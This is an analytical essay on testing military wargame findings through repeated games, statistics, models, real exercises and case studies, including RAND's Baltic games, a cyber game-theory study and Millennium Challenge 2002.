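Whatever the method, the team should change as little as possible between rounds. But when two games are a year apart, the second may need new players, an updated scenario and repairs to the rules. If the players signalled in the first game but not in the second, any one of these changes or a combination of them could be responsible, and testing every combination would take eight games.

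A computer model can be run enough times to search many combinations of conditions. The RAND dissertation reports 192 runs of GIST, covering every combination of five factors, one of which was how much more slowly the United States develops space systems than its rival. This delay had an observable effect in only 10 of the 64 sets of other conditions, and in all 10 both sides had weapons from the start. A series of manual games could not have isolated those conditions.

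Designers of manual games have to rely on restraint and good records instead. Bartels asks them to document every necessary change openly, so that sponsors can judge what a comparison is worth. A useful log entry states what changed, why, and which earlier findings the change might affect. If the rules need repair, the team can replay the old scenario under the new rules before changing anything else. The log should also record any move from a game to a model, because the model uses a formula to pick the best option, while in the game a person argued about it.

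### What repetition shows

Suppose the designers run the space game four more times without changes, and players signal in all four. If players signal in a share p of all such games, the chance of seeing it four times out of four is p⁴. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

Even if players signal in all four games, they could therefore still do so in slightly less than half of such games overall. A fifth game with signalling would raise the lower bound on that rate to 0.55. The designers would need 14 games in total, all with signalling, to put the bound above 0.8, and 29 to put it above 0.9. If players signalled in only three of the four games, the bound would drop to about 0.25.

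The bound applies only to similar players in the same scenario. Four groups of American officers playing one crisis cannot show what Chinese officers would do, or what the Americans would do in another crisis. If the map biases players towards a decision, as SIGNAL's did, it will do so in every run. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they are not if the first group tells the second what happened or if one facilitator steers all four groups towards the same discussion.

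Analysts can also mistake chance for a pattern when they look for patterns only after the games are over. If a recorder tracks twenty behaviours over four games, and each has an even chance of appearing in any one game, the chance that a given behaviour appears in all four is 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the twenty does is about 72%. The games that suggested a question should therefore not count as evidence for the answer. The team should write the question down and count only the games that follow.

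Small series are even weaker for comparisons. Suppose players signal in four games out of four against one opponent, and in one game out of four against another. If the opponent made no difference, and five of the eight games happened to include signalling, the chance that all four games against the first opponent would be among those five is 4 in 56, or about 7%. This is above the usual 5% threshold, even though the difference looks large.

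Four games can still be useful. The Hoover Institution holds that wargames are valuable mainly for understanding the choices that lead to an outcome, and wants analysts to look for patterns across games. If all four groups signal and give the same reason, the analyst has a mechanism to test. If each group gives a different reason, that would suggest the scenario left the players few options besides signaling.

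### Five games for designing a force

Ambler and colleagues propose a fixed order of games for an organisation redesigning a whole force. Bartels's procedure gives little guidance on which game should come first in such a redesign.

| Game | Question | How it works | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem | Will a future problem require a different force from today's? | Players argue out courses of action against a well-informed opposition | A theory of the problem, which senior leaders accept or modify |
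| 2. Concept | Can an existing way of operating deal with the problem, or is a new one necessary? | Two games with the same force limits, one using the existing approach and one the proposed concept | A concept good enough for further testing |
| 3. Gaps | Can today's force carry out the concept? | Players may use only existing means, under fairly rigid adjudication | The points at which the force fails |
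| 4. Required capabilities | What would a new capability have to do? | Play becomes tactical, and analysts collect data to measure the gaps | Initial performance requirements |
| 5. Solutions | Which equipment or other change meets the requirements? | Younger players, who would be the likely users, try out the options | Candidates for experiments with prototypes |

The second stage comes closest to a controlled test because it includes a game using existing methods as a baseline for the new concept. Without that game, a service could easily credit its concept with a success that today's forces would have had anyway. Ambler and colleagues still expect the results to be inconclusive about whether the concept would defeat an adversary.

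They warn that a service that skips or merges stages may approve a solution before it understands the problem, derive requirements from an unfinished concept, or substitute available technology for reasoning about operations. They are especially wary of new equipment in the third game, where the purpose is to see the present force fail. For example, a service might give the players a promising reconnaissance drone at that stage. The players find the enemy, win, and conclude that the gap was in reconnaissance. Without the drone, they might have discovered that their ships would run out of fuel before they could act on information about the enemy's location.

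A service that runs the whole sequence still has to repeat games within a stage to learn whether a finding recurs. From the first game to the fifth, the players, the rules and the level of detail all change, which goes against Bartels's advice for comparing results. If a concept does well in the second game and badly in the third, the difference may come from the concept or from the stricter adjudication.

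A fixed sequence of games can become a formality. An office that already wants a certain weapon can hold five games, find a problem in the first and recommend the weapon in the fifth. Designers have resisted rigid procedure for other reasons too. The US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) calls wargaming more an art than a science, and says that procedures should not limit designers' creativity and flexibility. One benefit that Ambler and colleagues claim for the framework is that it spares a service from re-examining parts of a design that it has already validated. But if "validated" means only that an earlier game went well, a mistake in those parts could go uncorrected.

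Ambler and colleagues have partial answers. They do not claim that the framework is predictive, they want other forms of analysis alongside the games, and they expect planners to go back when a later game exposes a fault. Their case for some common order is also stronger now that the Defense Department has abolished its Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System and directed the services to validate their own requirements. But they do not describe any service that has run all five games, and the games they cite for the Marine Corps' Force Design 2030 relate mainly to the second stage.

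The order of the questions is sound, and most of the danger comes from holding the games only because the process requires them. A sponsor can reduce that danger by writing down, before each game, which result would stop the project or send it back a stage. There is no point in holding the first game if it cannot show that today's force is adequate. After a few years, anyone could check the record, and if no game had ever stopped a project or sent it back, the series would have become a formality.

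### Records for an analyst who was absent

Months may pass between a game and its follow-up, and the people who do the modelling may never have met the players. They need to be able to reconstruct each important decision without asking anyone. For that they need:

- the exact version of the rules, map, scenario and probability tables, with the log of changes since the last game;
- each player's role in the game and relevant experience outside it;
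- the expectations that players and designers wrote down beforehand;
- every order, with its time, what the player knew at that moment, the options the team rejected and the reason it gave;
- every ruling, with the dice roll or the argument behind it, and a note of any case in which an umpire overrode the rules;
- the list of surprises, and of the questions that came out of them.

Recorders probably omit what the player knew more often than any other item, because everyone in the room takes it for granted. An analyst who reads only that a team attacked a satellite on the third turn cannot tell whether the team ignored a signal or never received one.

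The team has to check these records while the players are still there. According to *The Data Collection and Management Plan*, a guide from the Naval Postgraduate School, a well-organised team tracks during play which data it still lacks, adjusts the game to obtain the most critical data, and keeps surveys and interviews in reserve. The records should mark which answers came from those interviews, because a reason a player gives the next morning, knowing how the game ended, is weaker evidence than one written down with the order.

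OPAnalytics describes two later reports, a compilation of insights within about 30 days and a final analytical report within about six months. Weaker evidence may suffice for the compilation, but where an insight is controversial, it should include the evidence for the opposing view. If the next game is four months away, its designers may have only the compilation to work from, so the sponsor should either postpone the game or pay for faster analysis.

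A report alone is seldom enough to reanalyse a game. The U.S. Naval War College's *Game Reports* contain the problem, the purpose, an outline of the process, and the observations, insights and recommendations. To check whether a recommendation depended on one lucky dice roll, an analyst also needs the orders and rulings. Most of the college's reports are also classified, and only people with access to secure government networks can read them. The Hoover Institution is building an open archive of wargames and their data, which would let outsiders check the count behind a claim such as "players signalled in every game".

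## Testing a game's claims with models and data

To test a game's claim with a model, an analyst isolates the claim, chooses a measure of effectiveness, and sets the model's parameters from sources other than the game. The analyst then varies the parameters and reports the values at which the conclusion reverses. RAND's games on the defence of the Baltic states are a good example because their designers published the main result as a number and others have since checked parts of it.

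### RAND's Baltic games

RAND ran the games between the summer of 2014 and the spring of 2015. *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (Shlapak and Johnson, 2016) describes a map of hexagons 10 km across, on which players moved battalions and aircraft squadrons. The players were RAND analysts, along with officers and civilians from the American armed services and a NATO naval command. In the games, NATO had about a week of warning, enough to fly in light infantry but not to bring up tanks. Russia attacked with about 27 battalions.

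In every game, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both within 36 to 60 hours. The team then tried stronger NATO forces and found that about seven brigades, three of them heavy armoured ones, could prevent such a quick defeat if they were in place when the fighting started.

Shlapak and Johnson write only of "multiple" games, so it is hard to judge how far luck with the dice could explain the pattern. If there were ten games, for example, all with the same result, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the probability of that result would be about 0.74. An error in the basic structure of the rules could have affected every game, because the designers kept that structure throughout, even as they refined the rules.

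### From a claim to a number: can the trucks keep up?

The 60-hour result combines the claims that Russian units can beat or bypass light infantry, cover the distance in time, and get enough fuel and ammunition on the way. Alex Vershinin, an American army officer who worked on modelling and simulation, examined the claim about fuel and ammunition in *Feeding the Bear* (War on the Rocks, 2021).

The amount an army's trucks can deliver depends on how many round trips each can make in a day. Vershinin assumes an average speed of 45 miles per hour, an hour to load, an hour to unload and a 12-hour working day. A round trip to a unit d miles away then takes 2 + 2d/45 hours. A truck can make three trips a day to a unit 45 miles away, two at 90 miles and one at 180. An army with just enough trucks to supply itself at 45 miles would receive a third less than it needs at 90 miles and two thirds less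 at 180.

The other parameters come from the organisation of the Russian army. The brigade that supplies a field army has 150 general cargo trucks. The field army has 56 to 90 rocket launchers, and each launcher needs a full truckload to reload, so replacing a single volley takes up about half the cargo trucks. Vershinin concludes that the army could not advance more than about 90 miles from its supply dumps without a pause. By road, Tallinn is about 125 miles from the border and Riga is 130 to 170.

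In the Baltic case, Vershinin expects a pause of two or three days. Added to the games' 36 to 60 hours, that makes 84 to 132 hours. Vershinin estimates that a quick seizure would have to be complete within 96 hours, after which a NATO rapid-reaction force could arrive. Only a fast advance with a short pause would meet that deadline.

The formula also shows what would reverse this conclusion. At 130 miles a round trip takes 7.8 hours, so a truck could make two a day if it ran for 15.6 hours instead of 12, or if it averaged 65 miles per hour. That speed is implausible for a convoy in a war, but a second driver in each cab could plausibly allow the longer day, which would double the supplies arriving at that distance. The 90-mile limit also depends on how much the army consumes, and Vershinin admits that much of this is hard to estimate. The calculation is a good reason to doubt the timetable,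 but not the claim that NATO's forces were too weak to hold, since Vershinin agrees that Russia had ample combat power.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, about three months after Vershinin's article appeared, supplied data from a real war. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers who had worked on the games, compares them with Russia's performance. Supply problems had affected the Russian army from very early on, which Gentile and colleagues thought raised questions about a rapid advance on the Baltic capitals. Its troops were also worse equipped and less well trained than expected. But Russia had not prepared for serious resistance in Ukraine, whereas the games assumed that it would prepare properly for a war with NATO. Gentile and colleagues warn against assuming that Moscow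 would make the same mistake twice. The war is therefore stronger evidence about Russian logistics than about the games' 60-hour result.

### Claims that need game theory or history

Simulation suits claims about movement, supply and losses, where the analyst knows roughly what each side will try to do and wants to know whether it can. Much of the criticism of the Baltic games concerned other things, such as Kofman's (2016) argument in *Fixing NATO Deterrence in the East* that the games had the wrong Russian force, plan and aim.

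A simulation can vary the size of the Russian force. Kofman expected Russia to bring several times more troops. *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016), the reply from RAND's designers, says they had tested the stronger NATO force of seven brigades against a Russian force 60 to 80 percent larger than the original, a test their public report had not mentioned. If the original was 27 battalions, the larger force was 43 to 49, while "several times" would mean at least about 80. The reply does not give the number of Russian battalions at which seven brigades would fail, which would do most to settle this part of the argument.

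Kofman also thought that Russia would ignore the capitals, attack through Belarus and cut off the Baltic states from Poland. A larger NATO garrison would then mean more hostages. Game theory suits this kind of claim about how an opponent adapts. The analyst lists each side's options, estimates what each combination is worth to each side, and looks for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. In the games, several Russian teams tried a plan similar to Kofman's alongside an attack further north, but most preferred to stay closer to their own bases.

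Neither method can establish what Russia wants. Evidence of that has to come from doctrine, past campaigns and the people who make such decisions. Kofman saw no reason for Russia to conquer whole countries to show that NATO was weak, when seizing a few square metres might be enough. He pointed out that Russia had been quietly moving the border of South Ossetia into Georgia. Mueller and colleagues replied that planners should prepare for what an adversary is able to do, because intentions are hard to predict. That is a reasonable defence of the scenario, but it makes the result conditional. Russia would win quickly if it attacked in this way.

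The seven-brigade finding holds only if someone orders the brigades to fight. The Independent's *Wargame simulating Russian attack on Nato suggests Kremlin could 'achieve goals'* describes a later game about a Russian move into the Lithuanian town of Marijampole. The United States declined to invoke NATO's mutual-defence clause and a brigade already in Lithuania did not intervene, so no change to the combat tables would have altered the outcome.

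| Claim | Suitable method | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Russian units can reach Riga within 60 hours | Simulation of movement, supply and losses | The advance halts for lack of supplies under most plausible values |
| Seven brigades would leave Russia without a cheap way to win | Game theory | Another move, such as cutting the land route from Poland, becomes Russia's best option |
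| Russia would aim for a capital | Study of doctrine and past campaigns | Its leaders have consistently preferred smaller seizures |
| NATO's brigades would fight from the first hour | Study of how allied governments authorise force | Authorisation has usually taken longer than the game allows |

Bartels credits the Baltic games with showing which parts of the problem deserved detailed technical study. One such follow-up, *Assessing the Conventional Force Imbalance in Europe* by Boston, Johnson and colleagues, compared the forces available to each side. It found that Russia had kept a mobile force with heavy firepower, well suited to fighting near its own border. This finding supports one of the games' inputs, the imbalance of forces, but does not test how fast the stronger side would advance. Johnson also worked on the games, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

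### When the game and the model share their tables

A model is a poor check on a game if both take their numbers from the same source. RAND's combat tables drew partly on Lanchester equations, in which each side's losses depend on the other side's strength, and partly on the results of separate computer models. The strengths of air units came from models of engagements, missions and whole campaigns. Mueller and colleagues cite this modelling in defence of the games, and it is a sound way to adjudicate them. But suppose an analyst ran those same models and they also put Russian troops outside Riga in 60 hours. If the tables overrate tanks against infantry in a city, the models will contain the same error, so the agreement would mainly show that RAND had copied the numbers correctly.

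Bayes' rule measures how little such agreement is worth. Let a be the chance that the model agrees with the game if the game's claim is true, and f the chance that it agrees if the claim is false. For an analyst who starts with a belief p in the claim,

P(true, given agreement) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose an analyst gives a game's claim even odds (p = 0.5) and tests it with a model that uses the same tables as the game. Suppose also that the model agrees with the claim 95% of the time when the claim is true and 90% of the time when it is false. Its agreement then raises the analyst's belief to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%. An independent model might agree only 80% of the time when the claim is true, because it has errors of its own, but 20% of the time when the claim is false. Its agreement would raise the analyst's belief from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%.

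The independent model is therefore a much better test, even though it looks less reliable, because its ratio of a to f is 4, compared with about 1.06 for the model with shared tables. It would take 26 agreements from models with shared tables to equal one from the independent model, and only if the 26 models made their mistakes independently, which models with shared tables do not.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If the model with shared tables contradicts the game, belief in the claim falls from 50% to 33%, because a contradiction occurs 5% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Since the model and the game use the same numbers, the disagreement probably comes from something else, such as the decisions or the order of events. Such a model is still worth running if it takes little effort, as long as nobody presents its agreement with the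 game as confirmation.

Analysts seldom know f, but they can estimate it roughly by entering a deliberately wrong value in the tables, adjudicating the players' recorded orders again by hand, and running the model with the same wrong value. If the game and the model still agree, comparing them cannot reveal an error of that kind. Analysts can reduce this problem by listing every input the two share and replacing as many as possible with values from exercises, past wars or another team's measurements. Vershinin's truck calculation is crude, but it has the advantage of using almost nothing from RAND's combat tables.

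Shlapak and Johnson chose a game because they considered existing models ill-suited to small forces manoeuvring over large, mostly open areas. They did not use a campaign model to confirm their games, so the original finding is not circular, but anyone who follows up the Baltic games with the models behind them risks circularity.

### Models built from the players' own estimates

A model can also be circular because its inputs come from the players. *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* (Colbert, Kott and Knachel, 2018) applied game theory to a tabletop game at the US Army Research Laboratory. Two teams of experts studied the control network of a fictional food-processing plant. The attackers proposed five attacks, including bribing an employee to install a rogue device and infecting a computer mouse with malware. The defenders proposed 15 protective measures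 and estimated the cost of each. The measures can be combined in 32,768 ways, so the analysis considered only four packages of measures and the option of doing nothing.

To reach the plant's controllers an attack has to penetrate several layers, and the model multiplies the chances of getting through each one to obtain a total chance P. If b is the value at stake, and C is what each side spends, the payoffs are

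attacker: b × P − C(attacker)

defender: b × (1 − P) − C(defender).

With these payoffs, the model had no equilibrium in which each side picks a single option, because in every pairing one side would have done better to switch. When Colbert and colleagues ignored costs and compared only the chances of penetration, they found such an equilibrium. The attackers use the infected mouse, the defenders buy the most expensive package, at $264,000, and the attack has a 25% chance of success. The cheapest package, at $65,000, leaves the same chance against that attack, so the extra money buys protection only against the other attacks.

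Colbert and colleagues' finding that the game has no equilibrium depends on b, the plant's value. They give b as $100,000, but the payoffs in their tables correspond to $1 million. With $100,000 and the same costs and probabilities, the game has an equilibrium in which the attackers bribe an employee and the defenders do nothing. The cheapest defensive package costs $65,000 and would halve the chance of a loss, which is worth $50,000 to the defenders. Doing nothing remains their best reply to the bribe until the plant's value passes $130,000.

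All the costs and probabilities came from the two teams, and Colbert and colleagues report no outcome of the tabletop that could have contradicted the model. They describe the model as an aid to the players, and it did expose an oddity in the attackers' estimates. The attackers' plan to infect the machine that writes software patches had a lower payoff than the mouse against all four packages, and was only $5,000 better against an undefended plant. Either the plan was not worth keeping or somebody had misjudged its chances. The model was therefore useful for checking whether the players' beliefs were consistent, but to learn whether they were true, the laboratory would have needed outside figures, such as the share of trial break-ins that succeed on a copy of the network.

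A team refined RAND's model of escalation on the Korean Peninsula by alternating workshops and wargames. The model had a similar weakness, because correcting a model after every game makes it fit those games better, whether or not the governments concerned would behave like the players. Bartels credits the model with considerable nuance, but doesn't say how many rounds there were or how well it predicted anything.

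One way to avoid this problem is to reserve the last game for testing the model. The team writes down what the model predicts, recruits players who took no part in the earlier rounds, and counts only the result of that game. This would test whether the model captures how such players decide. To test whether it captures how governments decide, the team would need records of real crises, such as North Korea's shelling of Yeonpyeong Island in 2010, ideally coded by people who had not seen the model.

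### Testing assumptions instead of outcomes

Jon Compton's project at the Pentagon's office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation examined the assumptions of games. According to Perla and colleagues, analysts ran existing models or built new ones in repeated rounds. They wanted a complete chain of reasoning from the inputs to the result, so that a reader could see why the game had come out as it did.

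Testing assumptions separately can expose errors that a test of the whole model would miss. If a result depends on six independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is only 53%. A model of the whole campaign may still give the expected answer because two errors cancel out. A check on one assumption, such as how far a tank battalion drives before it needs fuel, can use evidence specific to that assumption, often from a source that had no part in the game. The designers also learn exactly what to change next time.

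Perla and colleagues, who disagreed with Compton about who should be in charge of such work, do not name any assumption that a model overturned, so an outsider cannot tell how severe the tests were. A complete chain of reasoning makes a faulty table easier to find, but it does not guarantee a true conclusion, since every step could rest on that same table.

### When a model wrongly dismisses a game

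Analysts can make the opposite mistake and reject a sound finding because a model fails to reproduce it. Appleget and Cameron describe two common kinds of automated combat simulation in *Analytic Wargaming on the Rise* (2015). One represents forces in large blocks, often with Lanchester equations, and many of these models give the same answer every time. The other follows individual vehicles along scripted routes, runs the scenario many times and averages the results. Both contain very little human decision-making. Perla and Branting write that poor decisions in campaign analysis are "self-correcting".

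Averaging a model's results can hide a finding. Suppose an advance takes 40 hours if a certain bridge survives and 140 hours if the defenders destroy it, and the attackers must arrive within 96. In the model, the bridge has an 80% chance of surviving. The average time is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 140 = 60 hours, so the analysts report that the attack succeeds with 36 hours to spare. But no run takes 60 hours, and in one run out of five the attackers arrive 44 hours late.

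Now suppose that players in a game had recognized the bridge's importance and sent most of their aircraft against it. If this raises the chance of destroying it to 60%, the average becomes 100 hours and the attack fails. The conclusion reverses once the chance of destruction exceeds 56%. In a model with a fixed list of targets, the chance would never have reached 56%, however many times the analysts ran it, and they might have attributed the players' success to luck.

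More runs would not necessarily make the model's conclusion more reliable. Appleget and Cameron say that analysts largely ignored *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos, and Combat Models* (1991), which showed that even a very simple Lanchester model could behave chaotically. In such a model, a conclusion may reverse several times as one parameter rises. An analyst who tests only a low and a high value could miss these reversals, and should also test a series of values in between.

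Games can also correct models, as signalling did in RAND's space game. Appleget and Cameron report that US Army analysts came to see automated decision rules as too simplistic to assess combat completely. At White Sands Missile Range, they had people command the forces in Janus, a computer-based wargame, and put the resulting plans into an automated simulation. CNA likewise worked out tactical decision rules for a model of amphibious warfare in the early 1990s, and the Army later interviewed brigade commanders for a study of how many battalions a brigade should have. A RAND study of nuclear deterrence in the Baltics, *Role Nuclear Weapons Could Play in Deterring Russian Threats*, discusses using games with human players to test models of how leaders reason. The original Baltic games had left out nuclear use, among other things.

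A simulation that takes its plan from a game cannot confirm that real commanders would choose that plan. It can show how often the plan works when luck varies, though the simulated opponent will not adapt as a person would. In the bridge example, the analysts could run the model with their own target list and again with the players' orders, and report both the average and the share of late arrivals for each. If the attack fails only under the players' orders, the open questions are whether real commanders would give those orders and whether real aircraft could carry them out.

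## Testing a game's claims with real forces

Pournelle (2019), in *Can the Cycle of Research Save American Military Strategy?*, says that researchers use games to explore what a force can do, analysis to work out how best to do it, and real-world exercises, experiments and weapons tests to find out whether it can be done.

### Designing an exercise around one claim

In the invented bridge example, players sent most of their aircraft against a bridge on the attackers' route, which raised the chance of destroying it to 60%. Suppose the designers got this figure by assuming that the aircraft arrive in time on 90% of attempts and that a raid that arrives in time destroys the bridge two times out of three. An exercise can measure how often the aircraft arrive in time, but the chance that they then destroy the bridge has to come from weapons tests, because aircraft in an exercise don't bomb a real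 bridge.

Because exercises are expensive, planners should save them for claims that could change a decision and that they cannot check more cheaply. They do not need an exercise to measure a truck's fuel consumption, but they probably need one to find out how long a squadron takes to respond to an unexpected order, because the delay could arise in the headquarters, in maintenance or in the air.

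Before the exercise, the team uses the decision at stake to set what result would count against the claim. If planners would rely on the raid only with at least a 50% chance of destroying the bridge, the aircraft must arrive in time on at least 75% of attempts. For a series of 20 attempts, the team might decide that 11 or fewer timely arrivals count against the claim. Crews whose true rate was 75% would do that badly in only about one series in 25. Thompson warns that an analyst under pressure for quick results may look only for evidence that supports a hypothesis, when more time might have produced an equally persuasive case against it.

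For every attempt, someone has to record when the order went out, when each aircraft took off and when it reached the bridge. Thompson describes how such records go wrong. Commanders do not write down their reasons during a battle, observers miss spoken orders, and memories fade. Analysts then piece together the tracks and timeline from conflicting logs, and their many small judgements can change the overall picture. An instrumented range, which records positions automatically, removes much of this guesswork. Small, controlled exercises usually produce the best data, partly because crews with only one task can spare people to take notes, but they are much simpler than a battle.

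Most exercises exist mainly to train people, which can conflict with research. A good instructor stops a raid that is going wrong, explains the mistake and lets the crew try again, but a researcher would count the failed raid as the result. One solution is to reserve some attempts for research, without coaching, and leave the rest to the instructors. Readers then need to know which kind of attempt a report describes. Thompson describes reports to senior commanders that list the training objectives a force has met and contain little or no analysis, so a raid might be listed as a success simply because it took place.

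Finally, the analysts update the model with the results. If the aircraft arrive in time on 10 of the 20 attempts, the analysts replace the assumed 90% arrival rate with 50%, and the chance of destroying the bridge falls from 60% to 33%. The 95% interval for the arrival rate is 30% to 70%, which gives a range of 20% to 47% for the chance of destroying the bridge. In the next game, players who want to send their aircraft would have to accept those odds or find a faster way to launch them.

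### Artificialities and the problem of correcting for them

An artificiality is a feature of an exercise that exists for safety, cost or convenience and would be absent from a real war. Thompson attributes them to the need to simulate combat, the goals of the exercise and players' exploitation of the rules. Some artificialities make the defenders' task easier than in war, and others make it harder.

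| Artificiality at sea | Consequence | Side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that umpires judge destroyed keep flying | They clutter the defenders' radar screens | Attackers |
| Ships seldom fire more than two missiles at one target | Their missiles last longer than they would in battle | Defenders |
| Manned aircraft play the part of enemy missiles | The targets are probably slower and easier to hit | Defenders |
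| No explosion tells a force that a missile has hit it | It may leave its radars off when it would have turned them on | Attackers |
| Each side knows exactly which ships the other has | A force can estimate how many submarines remain | Mostly defenders |
| Opposing submarines keep to separate depths to avoid collisions | Sonar detection ranges change | Unclear |

A fleet can also sail along the edge of the exercise area, knowing that the rules forbid an attack from outside it. Because exercises run in real time, controllers may hurry the two sides into contact to give crews more practice, so commanders can't choose when and where to fight. Perla and Branting add that planners usually simplify political decisions or assume them away, and that fleet and theatre commanders seldom take part.

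Thompson argues that a carrier group that successfully engages 70% of the aircraft attacking it in an exercise would not necessarily do the same in a war, even with the same tactics in the same scenario. Some artificialities of the exercise lowered the figure and others raised it, and Thompson knew of no accurate way to adjust for them. Analysts did not even know whether the total correction should be positive or negative. They also could not tell whether 70% was good or bad, because no model could predict how a given force ought to perform in a given exercise.

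Thompson still thought such numbers were better than a blind guess, as long as people with professional experience judged the effect of each artificiality separately. If one tactic does far better than another, the conclusion that it is better may hold even if the measurements are wrong by 30%.

### Comparing two methods under the same artificialities

Comparing two methods in the same exercise avoids part of the problem. Suppose crews stop 50% of attacks with their usual method and 70% with a new one, on the same range, with the same umpires and against the same imitation missiles. If the artificialities affect both methods equally, the new method is probably better, though neither figure is a forecast for a war.

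That condition can fail. Suppose the new method requires ships to keep their radars off. In an exercise, the crews might leave them off for hours after an attack that would have set the ships on fire in a war, which would make the new method look better than it is. The team should therefore check whether each artificiality on the list favours one of the two methods.

The same crews can try both methods, with half starting on the old one so that practice does not favour either. If each crew instead made one attempt with only one method, the exercise would need about 93 attempts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Few exercises allow so many, which is a reason to test large improvements first.

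An artificial condition in an exercise can also strengthen a finding if it clearly favours the side that loses. If hunters know how many submarines are in the area and still cannot find them, they would probably do no better in a war.

Some findings hardly depend on the size of a correction. Thompson thought that exercises were very good at revealing procedures that crews cannot follow, and that competition between the two sides could expose enemy moves nobody had anticipated. The best-known example of such a move occurred in Millennium Challenge 2002.

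### Millennium Challenge 2002: the lost fleet

U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the American services to fight together, described Millennium Challenge as the largest joint experiment the country had ever conducted. Congress required the experiment, which ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), an article by an analyst at the command, reports that it cost $250 million and had 13,500 participants. Real forces operated at nine sites, while other participants fought a simulated war at 17 sites using 42 linked computer models.

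*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (Kernan and Cash, 2002), a Pentagon press briefing, gives the organisers' account. General Buck Kernan headed the command, and Major General Dean Cash directed its experiments. Cash said the concept under test, "rapid decisive operations", had begun in a tabletop war game about two and a half years earlier. The aim was to win in weeks where the armed forces had needed months.

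Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who led the opposing force, wrote a secret report on the event, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002). The report quotes the command's plan for analysing the results, which defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, but not rejecting it. Cash told reporters that an experimenter should want a concept to fail and should then document why, which is a much better standard than the plan's.

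For *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) interviewed most of the relevant senior officials. Van Riper's side, Red, had 90 people and represented a hostile force in the Gulf. The American side, Blue, had 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Blue issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper expected the invasion that day and struck first. To avoid interception, Red had sent its most sensitive orders by courier and signalled aircraft with lights. It fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives attacked the fleet. Within about ten minutes Red had sunk 19 simulated ships, including the carrier.

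Controllers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, they had worked backwards from the fewest ships Blue needed to continue.

### Whether the attack would have worked

Kernan gave two technical reasons to doubt the result. Real ships taking part in the landings had to stay in designated training lanes near the coast, and the simulation placed its fleet in the same positions. The Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon, where its defences had more time to work. The organisers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems, which had been firing at civilian traffic.

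Both artificialities helped Red. A third, a flaw, prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. Van Riper reports that a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare checked its effect by removing every hit by an air-launched missile, and found that Blue would have lost just one ship fewer, the cruiser Antietam. This is the kind of separate judgement that Thompson recommended. But it does not answer Kernan's objections, and neither general mentions a replay with the fleet over the horizon and its defences on, which would not have needed any real ships. Without such a replay, the attack is a good reason to investigate the fleet's vulnerability, but poor evidence of how many ships a real attack would sink.

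The attack was better evidence about Blue's intelligence. The concept relied on "operational net assessment", a method of combining information about an enemy to predict its actions. Cash said that the controllers could see the attack coming but Blue's staff could not. The position of the ships does not explain that failure. Van Riper cites a mid-July assessment that had already noted signs that Red was training to hit a valuable American target with several kinds of missile at once. Red had also rehearsed with about two thirds of its aircraft on 26 July, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue.

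### The restrictions on Red

Some restrictions were in place before the attack. Red could not begin any significant offensive at night, because the organisers lacked the staff to run the simulation around the clock. Red also could not interfere with Blue's deployment in the weeks before play began, so Blue's ships started the war already in the Gulf. Other unrealistic conditions helped Blue directly. For example, it fired 67 more missile interceptors of one type than the Navy would have owned, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

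On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. In their messages, the controllers told Red's air-defence units to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and attack them. If that failed, the controllers would turn the units off themselves. Zenko reports that they also forbade Red to fire at Blue's transport aircraft, and Van Riper stepped down as commander.

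The controllers had Red's troops surrender two of four islands when Blue could not assemble enough force to take them all. When Blue could not find Red's commander, the controllers scripted his location every day until his planned death on 9 August. Van Riper concluded that the result was "preordained from at least 31 July", and that the organisers could credibly describe the event only as training.

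These interventions matter most when someone later cites the outcome as evidence. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, the commander of Blue's air component says that stealth aircraft were able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. Any success after 29 July may be due as much to the controllers as to the aircraft.

### The organisers' case for a restart

Kernan argued that Van Riper judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. In Kernan's view, an experiment has to create the conditions needed to examine each concept. Paratroopers and Marines were waiting to make real landings, and the C-17 transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because the services needed them for operations after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If the fleet had stayed sunk, thousands of people would have lost their training and the organisers would have learned nothing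 about the landings.

The same timetable was also the reason for the ban on chemical weapons. Van Riper intended to use sarin if Blue invaded the mainland. Kernan said that real commanders would have waited for the contamination to clear or landed elsewhere, but the organisers had neither the time nor another training area. He added that Van Riper knew exactly when certain things had to happen. In Thompson's terms, that is an advantage from knowing the rules. The controllers also told Van Riper that using the weapons was out of character for the Red commander they had created, but he disagreed.

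Kernan's reasons justify refloating the ships, but not treating what followed as a test of whether Blue could win. The organisers could have recorded the first battle as one result, restarted for the landings, and labelled the rest as training or a test of planning procedures. Kernan insisted in September 2002 that nobody had decided anything in advance. But the command's own final report, which Zenko quotes, states that controllers restricted Red until "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory.

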